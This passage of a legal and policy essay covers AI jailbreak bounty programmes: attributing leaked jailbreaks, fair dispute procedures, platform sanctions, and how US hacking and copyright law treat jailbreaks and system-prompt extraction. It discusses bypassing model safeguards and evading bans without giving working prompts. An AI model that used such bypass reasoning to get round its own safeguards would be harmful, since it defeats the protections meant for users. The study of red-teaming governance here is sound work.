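The two prompts are the same, and the only difference is how common the feature is among people who have never seen the report. Accusers rarely check this. The developer could estimate it by looking for the feature in reports it received before the tester's. If none of 20 earlier reports contains a secretary, the true share could still be as high as 14%, which would give a probability of about 62%.

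The result also depends on the starting figure. An arbiter who began at 5% instead of 20% would reach only 49%, even if the secretary appeared in just 5% of rediscoveries. There is no exact way to choose the starting figure, so she should try several and check whether her conclusion changes.

She should also avoid counting one similarity twice. If both prompts mention a secretary and a typewriter, the typewriter adds very little evidence, because anyone who thinks of a secretary may well think of a typewriter. Treating it as separate evidence of the same strength would raise the probability from 82% to almost 99%.

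Even a confirmed leak may not have come from the accused tester. If she and three of the developer's employees had seen the report, and all four were equally likely to leak it, an 82% chance that it leaked would mean only about a 20% chance that she leaked it.

### Which evidence helps, and who holds it

In 2012, attack code for a flaw in Windows appeared on a Chinese website shortly after Microsoft released the patch. Luigi Auriemma had found the flaw and sold it to the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which passed it to Microsoft. Microsoft then shared information about it with security companies in its Active Protections Program so that they could prepare defences. The code could therefore have come from several sources, and Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak* reports that people speculated about both Auriemma and ZDI.

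According to Infosecurity Magazine, the code included data that Auriemma had written and sent to ZDI. This practically ruled out an independent rediscovery, but anyone who had received his report could still have been the source. iTnews' *Chinese firm leaked RDP exploit code* reports that the code also contained the text "MSRC11678", an apparent reference to Microsoft's security team. This suggested that the version was made at Microsoft, after Auriemma and ZDI had handed over their material.

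The marker could not show whether the leak came from Microsoft's staff or from a partner. Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) announced that one partner, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had broken its NDA and had been removed from the programme. Microsoft didn't explain how it had identified DPTech. It may well have had good evidence, but outsiders had to trust a company that was one of the possible sources of the leak.

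AI developers can plant similar markers. A post that contains the test questions from Anthropic's biology bounty probably comes from somebody connected with the programme, but if everyone has the same questions, the post doesn't show who leaked them. A developer could word the questions slightly differently for each participant. Ten questions with two versions each allow 1,024 different sets, but a leaker who posted only three questions would reveal only which of eight groups she belonged to. Participants could also compare their copies and remove the differences. The versions must be equally difficult, or the bounty will be unfair.

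Submission times can establish whether a tester reported an exploit before it was published, but not whether she was the one who published it. 0DIN uses its own database clock to decide which duplicate reports share a bounty, so a tester who disputes the recorded time needs a dated receipt or a hash.

Account logs are more informative if the developer searches all accounts, not only the accused tester's. Her logs might show that she had run the exact published prompt days earlier, while other logs might show that three unconnected accounts had been trying similar prompts before she sent her report. Even a full search can miss evidence, because somebody else may have developed the jailbreak on another company's model or an open-weight one.

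The developer usually holds the logs, the submission records, the earlier reports and the list of employees who saw the exploit. It also has reasons to blame a tester, since that is less embarrassing than finding a leak among its own staff and may save it up to $35,000 if the rules allow it to withhold the reward. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers already grade jailbreaks by rubrics that testers can't see. Keeping the evidence of a breach secret from the accused tester would create a similar problem, with more at stake for the tester.

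### A fair procedure

Anthropic's published terms for its biology bounty don't set out how the company would decide whether a participant had broken them. A programme that punishes breaches should publish a procedure for deciding this before a case arises.

The developer should first send the tester a written notice that identifies the rule, the post, the date and the reason for believing she was responsible, because she can't answer a message that only accuses her of violating the disclosure policy. The developer can block the exploit before she replies. If more leaks seem likely, it can also suspend her access to the test questions, as long as it treats this as a precaution and not as a finding against her.

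She should then see the evidence, including anything in her favour. The developer can remove other users' names from the logs and give the number of similar attempts instead of their text. If showing her the markers in the test questions would make them unusable in future, an independent expert could check them for her. She should also ask the developer at once to preserve its logs, since it may routinely delete them.

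The tester needs a fair chance to answer the accusation. Two weeks seems reasonable, since she must search old files and perhaps find an adviser. The developer should agree in writing that she can show her report and emails to the adviser and the arbiter, because defending herself might otherwise breach an NDA. A tester who works under a pseudonym should be able to reply through the bounty platform without revealing her name to the developer.

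The decision on whether a tester broke the rules shouldn't belong to the team whose safeguards failed, the team that pays the bounty or the people handling the publicity. A bounty platform is more detached, although the developer is its customer. In a small company, everyone may be too close to the dispute, so the company may need an outside expert.

Whoever decides should have the prompts compared blind. A reviewer could receive the published prompt and six private reports, one of them the accused tester's, and say which report the prompt most resembles, if any. When FAR.AI checked its automated judges, reviewers relabelled the answers on which the judges and the human labels disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and overturned 18 of the 84 human labels. Reviewers who know which answer their colleagues expect may be slower to notice such mistakes.

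The programme should state in advance how sure the arbiter must be, and require more certainty for heavier penalties. Even if the 82% in the invented example were accurate and only the tester could have leaked the report, about 18 of every 100 people punished in her position would be innocent. The arbiter should give written reasons for each of the five points separately, so that the tester knows which to challenge if she appeals. If the accusation fails, the developer should restore her access, pay any reward it has withheld and correct any public statements it has made about her.

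## Choosing a sanction: forfeiture, exclusion and loss of access

Once an arbiter has found that a tester broke a disclosure rule, several organisations may be able to punish her for it. If a participant in Anthropic's biology bounty posts a jailbreak on X, Anthropic can withhold her reward and close her account, and the platform that hosts the bounty can ban her from other companies' programmes too.

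The sanctions below run roughly from mildest to gravest, although a professional bounty hunter might prefer a small lawsuit to a permanent platform ban.

| Sanction | Who can impose it | How the tester can contest it | What it costs her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Programme or platform | A reply, or the platform's support staff | Little, unless she breaks a rule again |
| Loss of a reward | Programme | Mediation, then a contract claim | The unpaid reward |
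| Repayment of past rewards | Programme, if the contract allows it | Refusing to pay, and arguing in court that the clause is a penalty | Money she may already have spent |
| Removal from a programme | Programme | The programme itself, or mediation | Future rewards from one company |
| Platform ban | Platform | The platform's own review | Future rewards from many companies |
| Closure of her model account | Developer | The developer's appeal process | Saved conversations and a tool she may need for other work |
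| Withdrawal of research access or safe harbour | Developer | Negotiation, or a defence in court | Her research, or her protection from legal action |
| Contract claim | The party she promised confidentiality | A defence in court | Legal fees, and damages if she loses |

### Warnings and the platforms' ladders

HackerOne hosts bounties for Anthropic and Bugcrowd hosts them for OpenAI, and both platforms publish a scale of punishments. Under HackerOne's *Code of Conduct*, as it stood in late November 2026, a first "uncoordinated vulnerability disclosure" brings a final warning and a second brings a permanent ban. By comparison, a tester who behaves unprofessionally gets four warnings of increasing severity and a 12-month ban before a permanent one. Extortion brings an immediate permanent ban. HackerOne describes these sanctions as a minimum but reserves the right to reduce them.

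Bugcrowd's *Platform Behavior Standards* use points, which add up over time.

| Points | Example of behaviour that earns them | Sanction for that total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Contacting a company outside the platform | Coaching message |
| 2 | Revealing that a private programme exists | Warning |
| 3 | Threatening to disclose a flaw | Final warning |
| 4 | Disclosing a flaw without authorisation | Temporary suspension |
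| 5 or more | Returning under a new account after a ban | Platform ban |

Bugcrowd's point system can produce odd results. A tester who publishes without warning gets 4 points and a suspension, whereas one who threatens to publish and then does so gets 7 points and a ban. The harsher penalty is reasonable if the threat was a demand for money. But if Bugcrowd counted a polite notice of a publication date as a threat, it would punish testers for giving the advance warning that coordinated disclosure depends on.

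On Bugcrowd, offences worth 1 or 2 points normally expire after 12 months, but those worth 4 or 5 never do. A tester who published one flaw in 2026 could therefore reach the threshold for a ban in 2031 by pestering a company for updates, which earns 1 point. Bugcrowd can adjust the sanction, and a ban in this case would be harsh. HackerOne tells testers on its training site that warnings expire after 12 months, but its current code of conduct contains no such rule.

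Neither scale distinguishes between a vague description and a working attack. Both platforms also require permission to publish rejected reports. If HackerOne closes a report as not applicable and the tester then blogs about it, she faces the same starting sanction as someone who posts full instructions for exploiting an unfixed flaw.

If a tester submits a jailbreak through OpenAI's security bounty, which excludes jailbreaks, the company will reject it, but Bugcrowd's confidentiality rules will still apply. Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms* advise anyone who wants to keep the right to publish an out-of-scope flaw to report it directly to the company.

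### Losing an unpaid reward

The simplest financial sanction is to withhold a reward. On HackerOne, testers who disclose irresponsibly can forfeit any monetary reward. Under Bugcrowd's broader terms, a tester who commits a violation can forfeit all rewards "for current and future programs on the Bugcrowd platform". Under a literal reading, a tester who posted one jailbreak could lose the payment for an unrelated flaw that she reports to a different company next year.

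In its terms for testers, HackerOne (2026) requires them to cooperate with its internal mediation team before going to court or pursuing any other remedy against the company that ran the programme. Testers also agree not to sue HackerOne over that company's actions, and HackerOne accepts no liability for rewards that go unpaid because a tester broke the terms.

Google has a milder version of forfeiture. In its 2024 review of AI bounties, it asks testers for reasonable notice before they publish and rewards only those who give it time to fix the flaw. It sums this up as "we buy bugs, not silence". Google also comments on drafts if testers share them, and says it doesn't try to control which issues they disclose.

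In contract law, Google's requirement that testers give it time to fix a flaw before publishing is a condition, an event that must happen before a payment is due. A tester who publishes on the day she reports the flaw hasn't met the condition, so she never earned the reward and withholding it isn't a fine. The same reasoning applies to a bounty that pays only if the tester stays silent until a stated date.

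Under section 229 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's summary of US contract law, a court may excuse a failure to meet a condition if the result would be a disproportionate forfeiture, unless the condition was a material part of the agreed exchange. US courts often follow the Restatement, though it doesn't bind them.

Suppose a tester spends four months on a jailbreak, reports it properly and keeps a 60-day embargo for 59 days, then mentions in a talk that the jailbreak exists. Losing $35,000 would be severe compared with the harm, so she would have a fair argument under section 229. The developer would reply that confidentiality was central to the bargain. Her argument would be much weaker if she had posted the working prompt on the second day, because the developer would have lost the chance to act before attackers could.

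A company that claims to pay for bug reports, not for silence, might have trouble arguing that every day of silence was essential. But it could still argue convincingly that it needed time to fix the bug.

### Taking back money already paid

Once a developer has paid, it can't rely on a condition the tester met before payment to keep her silent. If it pays a week after accepting a report and wants her to stay silent for ten more years, it needs a continuing promise from her. To recover the reward if she breaks that promise, it would also need a repayment clause or a successful claim for some other remedy. Neither HackerOne's terms for testers nor Bugcrowd's Standard Disclosure Terms expressly require testers to return rewards already received.

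A court will treat a repayment clause as a penalty and won't enforce it if the sum is unreasonably large. Under Section 356 of the Restatement, parties can agree in advance how much one will owe for breaking a contract, but the amount must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it.

A clause requiring a tester to repay the full $35,000 for any breach would cover very different acts. One tester might post a dangerous prompt the day after being paid, causing a real loss that is hard to measure. Another might mention two years later that a long-resolved jailbreak once existed, which probably causes the developer no loss. Courts have traditionally been suspicious of clauses that set the same payment for serious and trivial breaches.

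English law gives developers somewhat more freedom in choosing sanctions. In *Cavendish Square Holding v Makdessi* (2015), a businessman had sold shares in an advertising group, promised not to compete with it and then broken his promise. Under the contract, he lost the remaining instalments of the price, and the buyer could acquire the rest of his shares at a reduced price. The UK Supreme Court upheld both terms. It held that a clause is a penalty if it imposes a detriment "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" the other party has in performance of the contract.

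The rule applies only to what the contract requires after a breach, not to the basic price. The judges gave different reasons for allowing the buyer to keep the instalments. They also considered that both sides had negotiated with expert advice. A tester who accepts a bounty's standard terms with one click is in a weaker position.

But the court also ruled against an ordinary motorist in *ParkingEye v Beavis*, which it decided at the same time. He had overstayed a two-hour limit in a free car park, and the operator could charge him £85 without showing that it had lost that much, because it had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available. A developer could similarly claim a legitimate interest in keeping a dangerous prompt private, but it would find it harder to defend a $35,000 charge for revealing an embarrassing flaw that it had already fixed.

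A developer can mostly avoid having to recover a reward by paying it in stages. It might pay $25,000 when it accepts a jailbreak and $10,000 when the embargo ends. A tester who publishes early then loses a payment she hasn't yet earned, rather than having to repay money she may have spent. Courts may not treat the second payment as unearned, but a staged reward is easier to defend than a demand for repayment. It would also give the developer a reason to set a definite end date for the embargo.

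### Removal from a programme and platform bans

A company can exclude a tester from its own bounty programme without asking the platform to ban her everywhere. HackerOne's *Banning Hackers* explains that companies can do this from a menu on one of her reports. She receives an email and can't submit new reports to that programme, but she can still comment on old ones, so she can keep answering the company's questions about any that are unpaid.

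A platform ban is far more severe, because someone who earns a living from bounties may lose access to hundreds of companies over a dispute with one. A ban can also make later flaws harder to report. OpenAI tells testers in its security bounty program to use Bugcrowd for all communication about vulnerabilities, so a tester banned from Bugcrowd who found a serious leak in ChatGPT would have to look for another way to report it.

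Bans are harder to evade for testers who want payment, because HackerOne allows pseudonyms but needs proof of identity before it can pay. A tester who only wants attention can continue under another name.

Before deciding on a sanction, Bugcrowd reviews the context and may talk to everyone involved. HackerOne promises on its training site to hear all parties where appropriate and to consider the tester's intent. A tester banned from Bugcrowd can ask for reinstatement after a year. Bugcrowd otherwise treats its decisions as final and private. This privacy protects the tester from public embarrassment but prevents others from checking whether Bugcrowd handles similar cases alike.

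Even CERT/CC, the neutral coordinator, can sanction misconduct. Its *VINCE Code of Conduct*, which governs the system where it coordinates reports, allows penalties ranging from a private warning to a permanent ban. A tester banned from both VINCE and a bounty platform would have few established channels left for reporting exploits.

### Closing accounts and withdrawing protection

A developer can also close a tester's account on the model itself. OpenAI lists violations of its usage policies or terms of service as grounds for deactivation. Testing a jailbreak usually means asking for prohibited content, so a developer can impose this sanction even if the tester never publishes anything, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* found.

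A developer that closes a tester's account should give the real reason. If it closes the account the day after she publishes but cites a prompt she sent six months earlier, it avoids having to prove that she broke a disclosure rule, and she may reasonably suspect that the old prompt was an excuse.

Anthropic rarely overturns account bans on appeal. According to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, which is about 3% of the number of appeals. Some of the appeals may have concerned earlier bans or still been pending. The figures cover all users, including spammers and fraudsters, so we can't tell from them how a tester with a good explanation would fare.

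Closing a tester's account does little to contain a jailbreak that is already public, because anyone who copied her prompt still has access to the model. Closure makes more sense as a precaution if she has special access, such as a version of the model with weaker safeguards, and seems likely to leak more.

Losing this special access could end a line of research for an organisation that tests models before release. The public would lose too, because the developer would be choosing its evaluators partly by how discreet they were about its failures.

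Safe harbour can also depend on how a tester reports a flaw. Apple's *Terms and Conditions* for its security bounty, which is not specific to AI, promise that good-faith research won't breach Apple's software licences if the participant responsibly reported it to Apple or intended to. If someone publishes without reporting, Apple could argue that the earlier research was never protected. The wording on intention might protect a tester who had already drafted a report when somebody else published the flaw.

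### A contract claim

If a tester has signed an NDA or accepted confidentiality terms, the party she made the promise to can sue for breach. HackerOne states that contracts arising from a programme are between the tester and the company, so the company would normally bring the claim.

Platforms differ on who owns a finding. HackerOne lets testers keep the rights to their work and takes a licence to use it. Bugcrowd requires testers to assign it the rights in their "testing results". A Bugcrowd tester who publishes her own discovery could therefore face an argument that she used something she no longer owned.

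Bugcrowd's definition of confidential information excludes information that is public or independently developed. A tester might argue that she developed the jailbreak herself, but the same terms classify every submission as the company's confidential information unless the programme states otherwise. She would have a better case if somebody else had already published the jailbreak.

Damages normally compensate for loss. A developer might struggle to show that one post caused a loss if attackers already had several other jailbreaks for the same model. The threat of a claim can still silence a tester, because even a successful defence takes time and money.

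### Known cases

There seems to be no well-documented public case of an AI developer or bounty platform punishing an external tester for publishing a jailbreak. Such cases may still exist, since Bugcrowd keeps its decisions private and an NDA that covers communications could stop a tester from complaining about being punished.

The closest examples come from social media. PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that Reddit closed a ChatGPT jailbreaking community, apparently without warning, for breaking a rule usually applied to interference with the site. It also reports that X added a ban on "jailbreaking" to its terms from 15 January 2026. Pliny the Liberator, who spotted the change, was still on X in June, when he posted his claim about Fable 5. Social media companies can punish people who have never joined a bounty, but closing a community affects people who discuss defences as well as those who share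 prompts.

An older software case shows how a suspension can end well. In *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2012), GitHub explains that a user had responsibly reported one vulnerability and worked with it on a fix. Two days later, he exploited another without reporting it, and GitHub suspended his account. After reviewing what he had done, GitHub found no malicious intent and restored the account. It also apologised for not explaining clearly how to report flaws, and added a section on this to its security policy.

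He had exploited a live system, which is more intrusive than describing a flaw. Even so, GitHub used the suspension to allow time to investigate, and lifted it after reaching a conclusion.

### What a tester stands to lose

Suppose a tester thinks her report has a 20% chance of being accepted for a $35,000 bounty. The amount she risks losing depends on when she publishes.

| When she publishes | Reward at risk |
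| --- | --- |
| Before the developer grades the report | $7,000 (20% of $35,000) |
| After acceptance but before payment | $35,000 |
| After payment | Nothing, unless she has to repay it |
| After rejection | Nothing |
| Without ever joining the programme | Nothing |

Now suppose that publication is worth $5,000 to her in reputation and job offers. Before grading, the threat of losing the $7,000 is enough to deter her if she is sure the developer would identify her. If she thinks the developer has only a 50% chance of proving that she was the source, her expected loss is $3,500, which is less than she gains by publishing, so the threat no longer deters her.

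Once a developer has rejected a red-teamer's report, forfeiture can't deter her from publishing, and this is probably when she most wants to publish. She may want to show that the developer was wrong, or at least get some credit for months of unpaid work. If the rejected jailbreak does work, the flaw may also be unfixed, which makes this one of the times when publication could do the most damage.

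Exclusion deters for longer than forfeiture. If a red-teamer whose report was rejected expects to submit two more a year, each with a 20% chance of earning $35,000, losing her place in the programme would cost her about $14,000 a year in expected rewards, before subtracting the value of her time. But the rejection may lead her to think the grading is unfair. If she now puts her chances at 5%, her place is worth only $3,500 a year. Unexplained rejections make both forfeiture and exclusion less effective.

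Most rewards are also much smaller than $35,000. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty* recommends minimum rewards of $200 for a low-severity flaw, $750 for medium, $2,000 for high and $5,000 for critical. It suggests roughly double those amounts or more for AI systems that have already been tested extensively. If a report has a 20% chance of acceptance, a researcher who forfeits a $750 reward loses only $150 on average.

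A hobbyist who never joined a bounty programme has no reward to forfeit and can't be excluded from it. A larger bounty might persuade her to join, but harsher programme penalties would only give her another reason to stay out. The only private sanctions left are usually account closure, removal from social media and a claim under the terms of service.

A second buyer can help keep a rejected jailbreak private. 0DIN pays only for findings that nobody has published. If a tester whose jailbreak was rejected elsewhere has a 20% chance of selling it to 0DIN for $2,500, publishing costs her an expected $500. This incentive is modest, but 0DIN would also try to notify the developer if it bought the jailbreak. An NDA that stops her from approaching 0DIN after a rejection removes this incentive to keep the jailbreak private.

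### When punishment backfires

Harsh sanctions can reduce unauthorised publication and still make the public less safe if they also reduce private reporting. Nobody seems to have measured this trade-off for jailbreaks. A developer can't easily count the reports that its sanctions deterred.

Like a strict NDA, the threat of punishment may keep some testers from joining and lead others to sell their findings. A criminal buyer won't check whether a tester has a platform ban. A permanent ban also removes the platform's main source of influence over a tester, because she has no future bounties to lose.

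The release of six Windows flaws in 2026 shows how badly a dispute with a researcher can end. Paganini (2026) reports in *Microsoft Calls the Zero-Day Dumps Irresponsible. The Researcher Says Microsoft Started It* that someone known as Chaotic Eclipse or Nightmare Eclipse published the flaws without notice, with working code. Attackers later used three of them. According to CPO Magazine, the releases began in April with a flaw in Microsoft Defender, and two more followed about two weeks later. Microsoft has since patched most of the flaws, though some fixes took a while.

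The researcher accused Microsoft of ignoring them first. Microsoft called the releases irresponsible, then faced a backlash for threatening legal action against researchers who publish without coordination. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Tries to Calm Legal Threat Fears After Zero-Day Disclosure Backlash* reports that there seems to have been a disagreement during the disclosure process, but the details are unknown.

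Barton-Cooper and Gleave present the case as a warning about vendors that overreach with legal threats or break good-faith commitments, but the evidence supports only part of this. The researcher had begun publishing before the public argument over legal threats, so those threats can't explain the first release. An earlier private dispute may have caused it, but only the two sides know what happened. The case is better evidence that a threat can alarm other people even when it comes too late to deter the person it targets.

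A ban's effect on other testers is important because they are watching. Transluce's exception lets it withhold notice from developers that repeatedly retaliate. One unfair ban probably wouldn't trigger that exception, but if a developer made a habit of such bans, Transluce could publish flaws on its website without telling the developer first.

Developers should still respond to serious breaches. If a tester could post a dangerous prompt, collect the full reward and keep her access to unreleased models, testers who respected the embargo would have reason to feel cheated. But observers should be able to tell that the developer is punishing a tester for endangering people and not for embarrassing the company.

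### Matching the sanction to the breach

A red-teamer's intent, the harm she caused and her earlier conduct should affect the choice of sanction. Harm means what the post added to the information already available. The developer should also consider what it gained from her report. If she reported a jailbreak in January, the developer blocked it in February, and she described it in general terms without permission in March, the developer got most of what it was paying for. Keeping the whole $35,000 would be excessive.

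Exclusion should usually have an end date. A year is long enough to cost a regular tester real money, and it leaves her with a reason to behave well afterwards. Even a permanently banned tester should have an address for reporting dangerous flaws, because refusing to read her reports would leave the model's users at risk.

The following scale applies when the tester had agreed to the rule and an arbiter has established the breach. It leaves out repayment because paying rewards in stages achieves much the same result with less legal risk.

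| What the tester did | Intent | Harm | Earlier breaches | Proportionate sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mentioned a resolved jailbreak without permission | To inform the public | None | None | Warning, with the full reward |
| Described an unfixed flaw in general terms a week early | Misread the date | Slight | None | Warning, with the full reward |
| Posted a working prompt with limited potential for misuse during the embargo | Wanted credit | Moderate | None | Loss of part of the reward |
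| Did the same again | Wanted credit | Moderate | One in the past year | Loss of the whole reward and removal from the programme for a year |
| Posted a dangerous prompt without reporting it | Careless about misuse | Serious | None | Removal for a year and loss of special research access |
| Posted another dangerous prompt | Knew the risk | Serious | One serious breach | Platform ban, with review after a year, and possibly a contract claim |
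| Sold a dangerous jailbreak to criminals, or threatened to post it unless paid | Malicious | Serious, or narrowly avoided | Any or none | Permanent platform ban, account closure and a contract claim |

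## Legal claims against a tester who publishes

A developer that can't punish a tester through a bounty programme may sue instead. In the simplest case, a tester opens an ordinary account on a public chatbot, types a role-play prompt in her own words, gets an answer that the safeguards should have blocked, and posts the prompt on X without telling the developer. She hasn't signed an NDA or used anyone else's password.

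No court seems to have ruled on a claim against a tester for publishing an AI model exploit. So lawyers have to argue from older cases on subjects such as police databases and DVD encryption, and some of these cases are much better comparisons than others.

### Whether a jailbreak is unauthorised access

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), its offences include intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Practically any computer connected to the internet is "protected". The Act also covers people who have some access but exceed it. Victims can also sue, though usually only if they lost at least $5,000 within a year.

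In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed what it means to exceed authorised access under the CFAA. A Georgia police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database for police work and his improper purpose did not change that. A person exceeds authorised access only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders. The court did not decide whether only a technical barrier can put information off limits, or whether a contract can too.

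It is therefore settled that a bad motive alone doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The tester was allowed to send messages to the model, and it answered her. She didn't open anyone's files, so on the most natural reading of *Van Buren* she never entered a part of the system that was off limits to her.

Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, disagrees. He argues that a developer's content restrictions are code that separates what users may obtain from what they may not, so anyone who deliberately bypasses them has passed a closed gate. He calls this prompt injection, though most of his examples are jailbreaks, and compares it to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website and gets restricted records back. He also argues that newly generated text is still information obtained from a computer, and that a carefully engineered prompt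 is evidence of intent.

Kilovaty also discusses an objection based on the work of Orin Kerr, who regards bypassing a real barrier as a crime, but not bypassing a speed bump. Kilovaty concedes that it is hard to say how good a safeguard must be to count as a real barrier. He suggests that the law might need a new approach that focuses more on the user's intent and how dangerous the content is. That may be a sensible basis for a new statute, but it is very different from asking whether part of a computer was off limits.

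The comparison with SQL injection fits some attacks better than others. If a customer gets a bookshop's assistant to fetch a stranger's order, she has obtained a stored record that the shop meant to keep from her. If she gets it to role-play as a retired detective, the model writes a new answer using the same weights it uses for everyone. A court could treat the first as hacking but not the second.

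How the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to a tester with no ties to the company is less settled than it looks. Andrew Auernheimer was involved in collecting about 114,000 iPad owners' email addresses from AT&T, using a program that changed a number in a web address. A jury convicted him under the CFAA in 2012. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state, so it never decided whether the access was unauthorised.

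The tester has the better argument, but according to Cohen and colleagues, no court had ruled as of August 2026 on how the CFAA applies to the most advanced AI models.

A developer would also have trouble connecting a CFAA claim to the publication. The Act mainly covers accessing and damaging computers, so the claim would have to rest on what the tester did before she posted anything. The developer might easily spend $5,000 on staff time after the post, but it would need to show that her access caused that expense. In *Van Buren* the court observed that the Act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms, such as corrupted files, and the cost of training a better filter is not obviously a harm of that kind.

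### Returning after a ban

The tester's position is weaker if the developer bans her and she returns under another name. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if the platform's users willingly share theirs. Facebook had sent Power Ventures a letter telling it to stop, but the company continued. A developer could argue that a ban similarly revokes the tester's access.

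*Power Ventures* predates *Van Buren*, and opinions differ on how far it still applies. *Authorization as Authentication in Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* argues that neither a cease-and-desist letter nor terms of service can create CFAA liability for using public web pages. That argument helps people who scrape open websites more than banned testers, because most chatbot accounts require a login.

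A dispute about AI agents may provide more guidance. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 for letting an agent operate on Amazon's site, according to Schwarz in *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. Amazon relied on both the CFAA and California's computer-access law. Jones Day reports that by May 2026 the Ninth Circuit was considering how such laws apply to AI agents. State laws also matter to testers because *Van Buren* interpreted only the CFAA.

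### The Justice Department's policy

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, do so in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn primarily to promote the security or safety of that type of product or its users. The department also said it wouldn't prosecute people merely for breaking a website's terms of service.

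The policy gives testers some protection, but the department can change it, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent a developer from suing. A tester who posts a dangerous prompt before reporting it might also struggle to show that she meant to avoid harm. Her good faith would be much easier to defend if she reported the prompt first and published only a general description.

It is also unclear which AI flaws count as security flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that tests for discrimination, inaccuracy and other problems may fall outside protections written for security research. Testers who look for behavioural flaws could therefore have less protection than those who look for ways to steal data. The centre noted that the Justice Department was exploring protection for people who disclose AI flaws.

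In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers. The order does not change the offence, but it would matter to a tester who ran a jailbroken model's attack code on a stranger's server, which was already illegal.

### Whether a refusal is a digital lock

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act bans circumvention, which means bypassing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure does this if, in ordinary use, people must apply information or a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. DVD encryption is the usual example, because a player needs the right key to read the disc.

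The Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201 every three years. According to the Library of Congress' *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), supporters of an exemption must show that section 1201 is more likely than not to hinder lawful uses of a particular class of works over the next three years.

In the 2024 review, researchers asked for an exemption for testing whether AI systems are trustworthy. They didn't get one, largely because the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, thought section 1201 didn't apply to their work (U.S. Copyright Office, *Section 1201 Rulemaking*, 2024).

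The Register considered separate filters, hidden instructions such as system prompts, and training models to refuse. She concluded that none effectively controls access, because they don't require the user to supply anything like a key, and a nearly infinite variety of prompts gets through. She cited a study in which OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even though nobody was attacking them.

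She added that a jailbreak probably wouldn't count as circumvention even if a safeguard were an effective control. The system handles a jailbreak prompt the same way as any other prompt, and nothing in the record showed that it disables anything. The closest thing to conventional circumvention was adding a string of apparently random characters to a request, but this may do no more to the model's training than clever wording does. She wrote that any consequences come from how the platform interprets its terms of service.

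The Register also concluded that opening a new account after a ban isn't circumvention, and neither is spacing out requests to stay within a rate limit. The CFAA could still apply to opening a new account, because the two laws have different tests.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the Copyright Office in these reviews, agreed on most of this but thought using a jailbreak to extract a hidden system prompt would be circumvention. NTIA has a point that a system prompt, unlike a newly generated answer, is an existing text the developer is trying to keep private. The Register's objection still applies, though, because training a model to withhold its prompt doesn't require users to supply a key, such as a password, to see it.

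The agencies also disagreed about whether section 1201 deters research. The Register found no specific example of anyone abandoning a project because of it. In one case, the image-generation company Midjourney banned a researcher twice, but he opened two more accounts and finished his project. There was no sign that the company had threatened him with section 1201. NTIA gave more weight to academics who said the law had a chilling effect. Research that never began is hard to document, so the lack of examples proves less than the Register suggests.

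The decision helps testers, but it isn't an exemption, and courts don't have to follow it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy explains that someone threatened under section 1201 now has grounds to call the threat baseless. Breaking the encryption on a company's model files could still violate the law. Suzy Wilson, an official at the Copyright Office, said the refusal was not a judgement on the research itself (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

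A tester who publishes may also violate section 1201's separate ban on distributing tools designed mainly for circumvention. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the hacker magazine *2600* from posting or linking to a program that unlocked DVDs. The temporary exemptions granted every three years don't apply to this ban. If the Register is right, a jailbreak prompt isn't a circumvention tool, and publishing it doesn't violate the ban. If a court disagreed, an exemption could protect the tester's testing but not her post.

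The next review has already started. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Register intends to recommend keeping every existing exemption in its current form except the one for repairing medical devices, which will get a full review. Gayed (2026) reports in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* that the Register plans to keep the exemption for good-faith security research. The Office has grouped the contested and new proposals into ten classes, and Gayed's partial list of them doesn't mention AI research. Supporters' comments are due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

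| What the tester did | CFAA | Section 1201 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typed a jailbreak from her own account | Probably lawful, but no court has ruled | Not circumvention, according to the Register |
| Opened a new account after a ban | Risky, especially after a clear order to stay away | Not circumvention, according to the Register |
| Extracted a hidden system prompt | Arguable | The Register and NTIA disagree |
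| Used a stolen access key | Unauthorised access | Courts disagree about stolen passwords |
| Broke the encryption on model files | Depends on how she reached the files | Likely circumvention, unless an exemption applies |

### Terms of service and trade secrets

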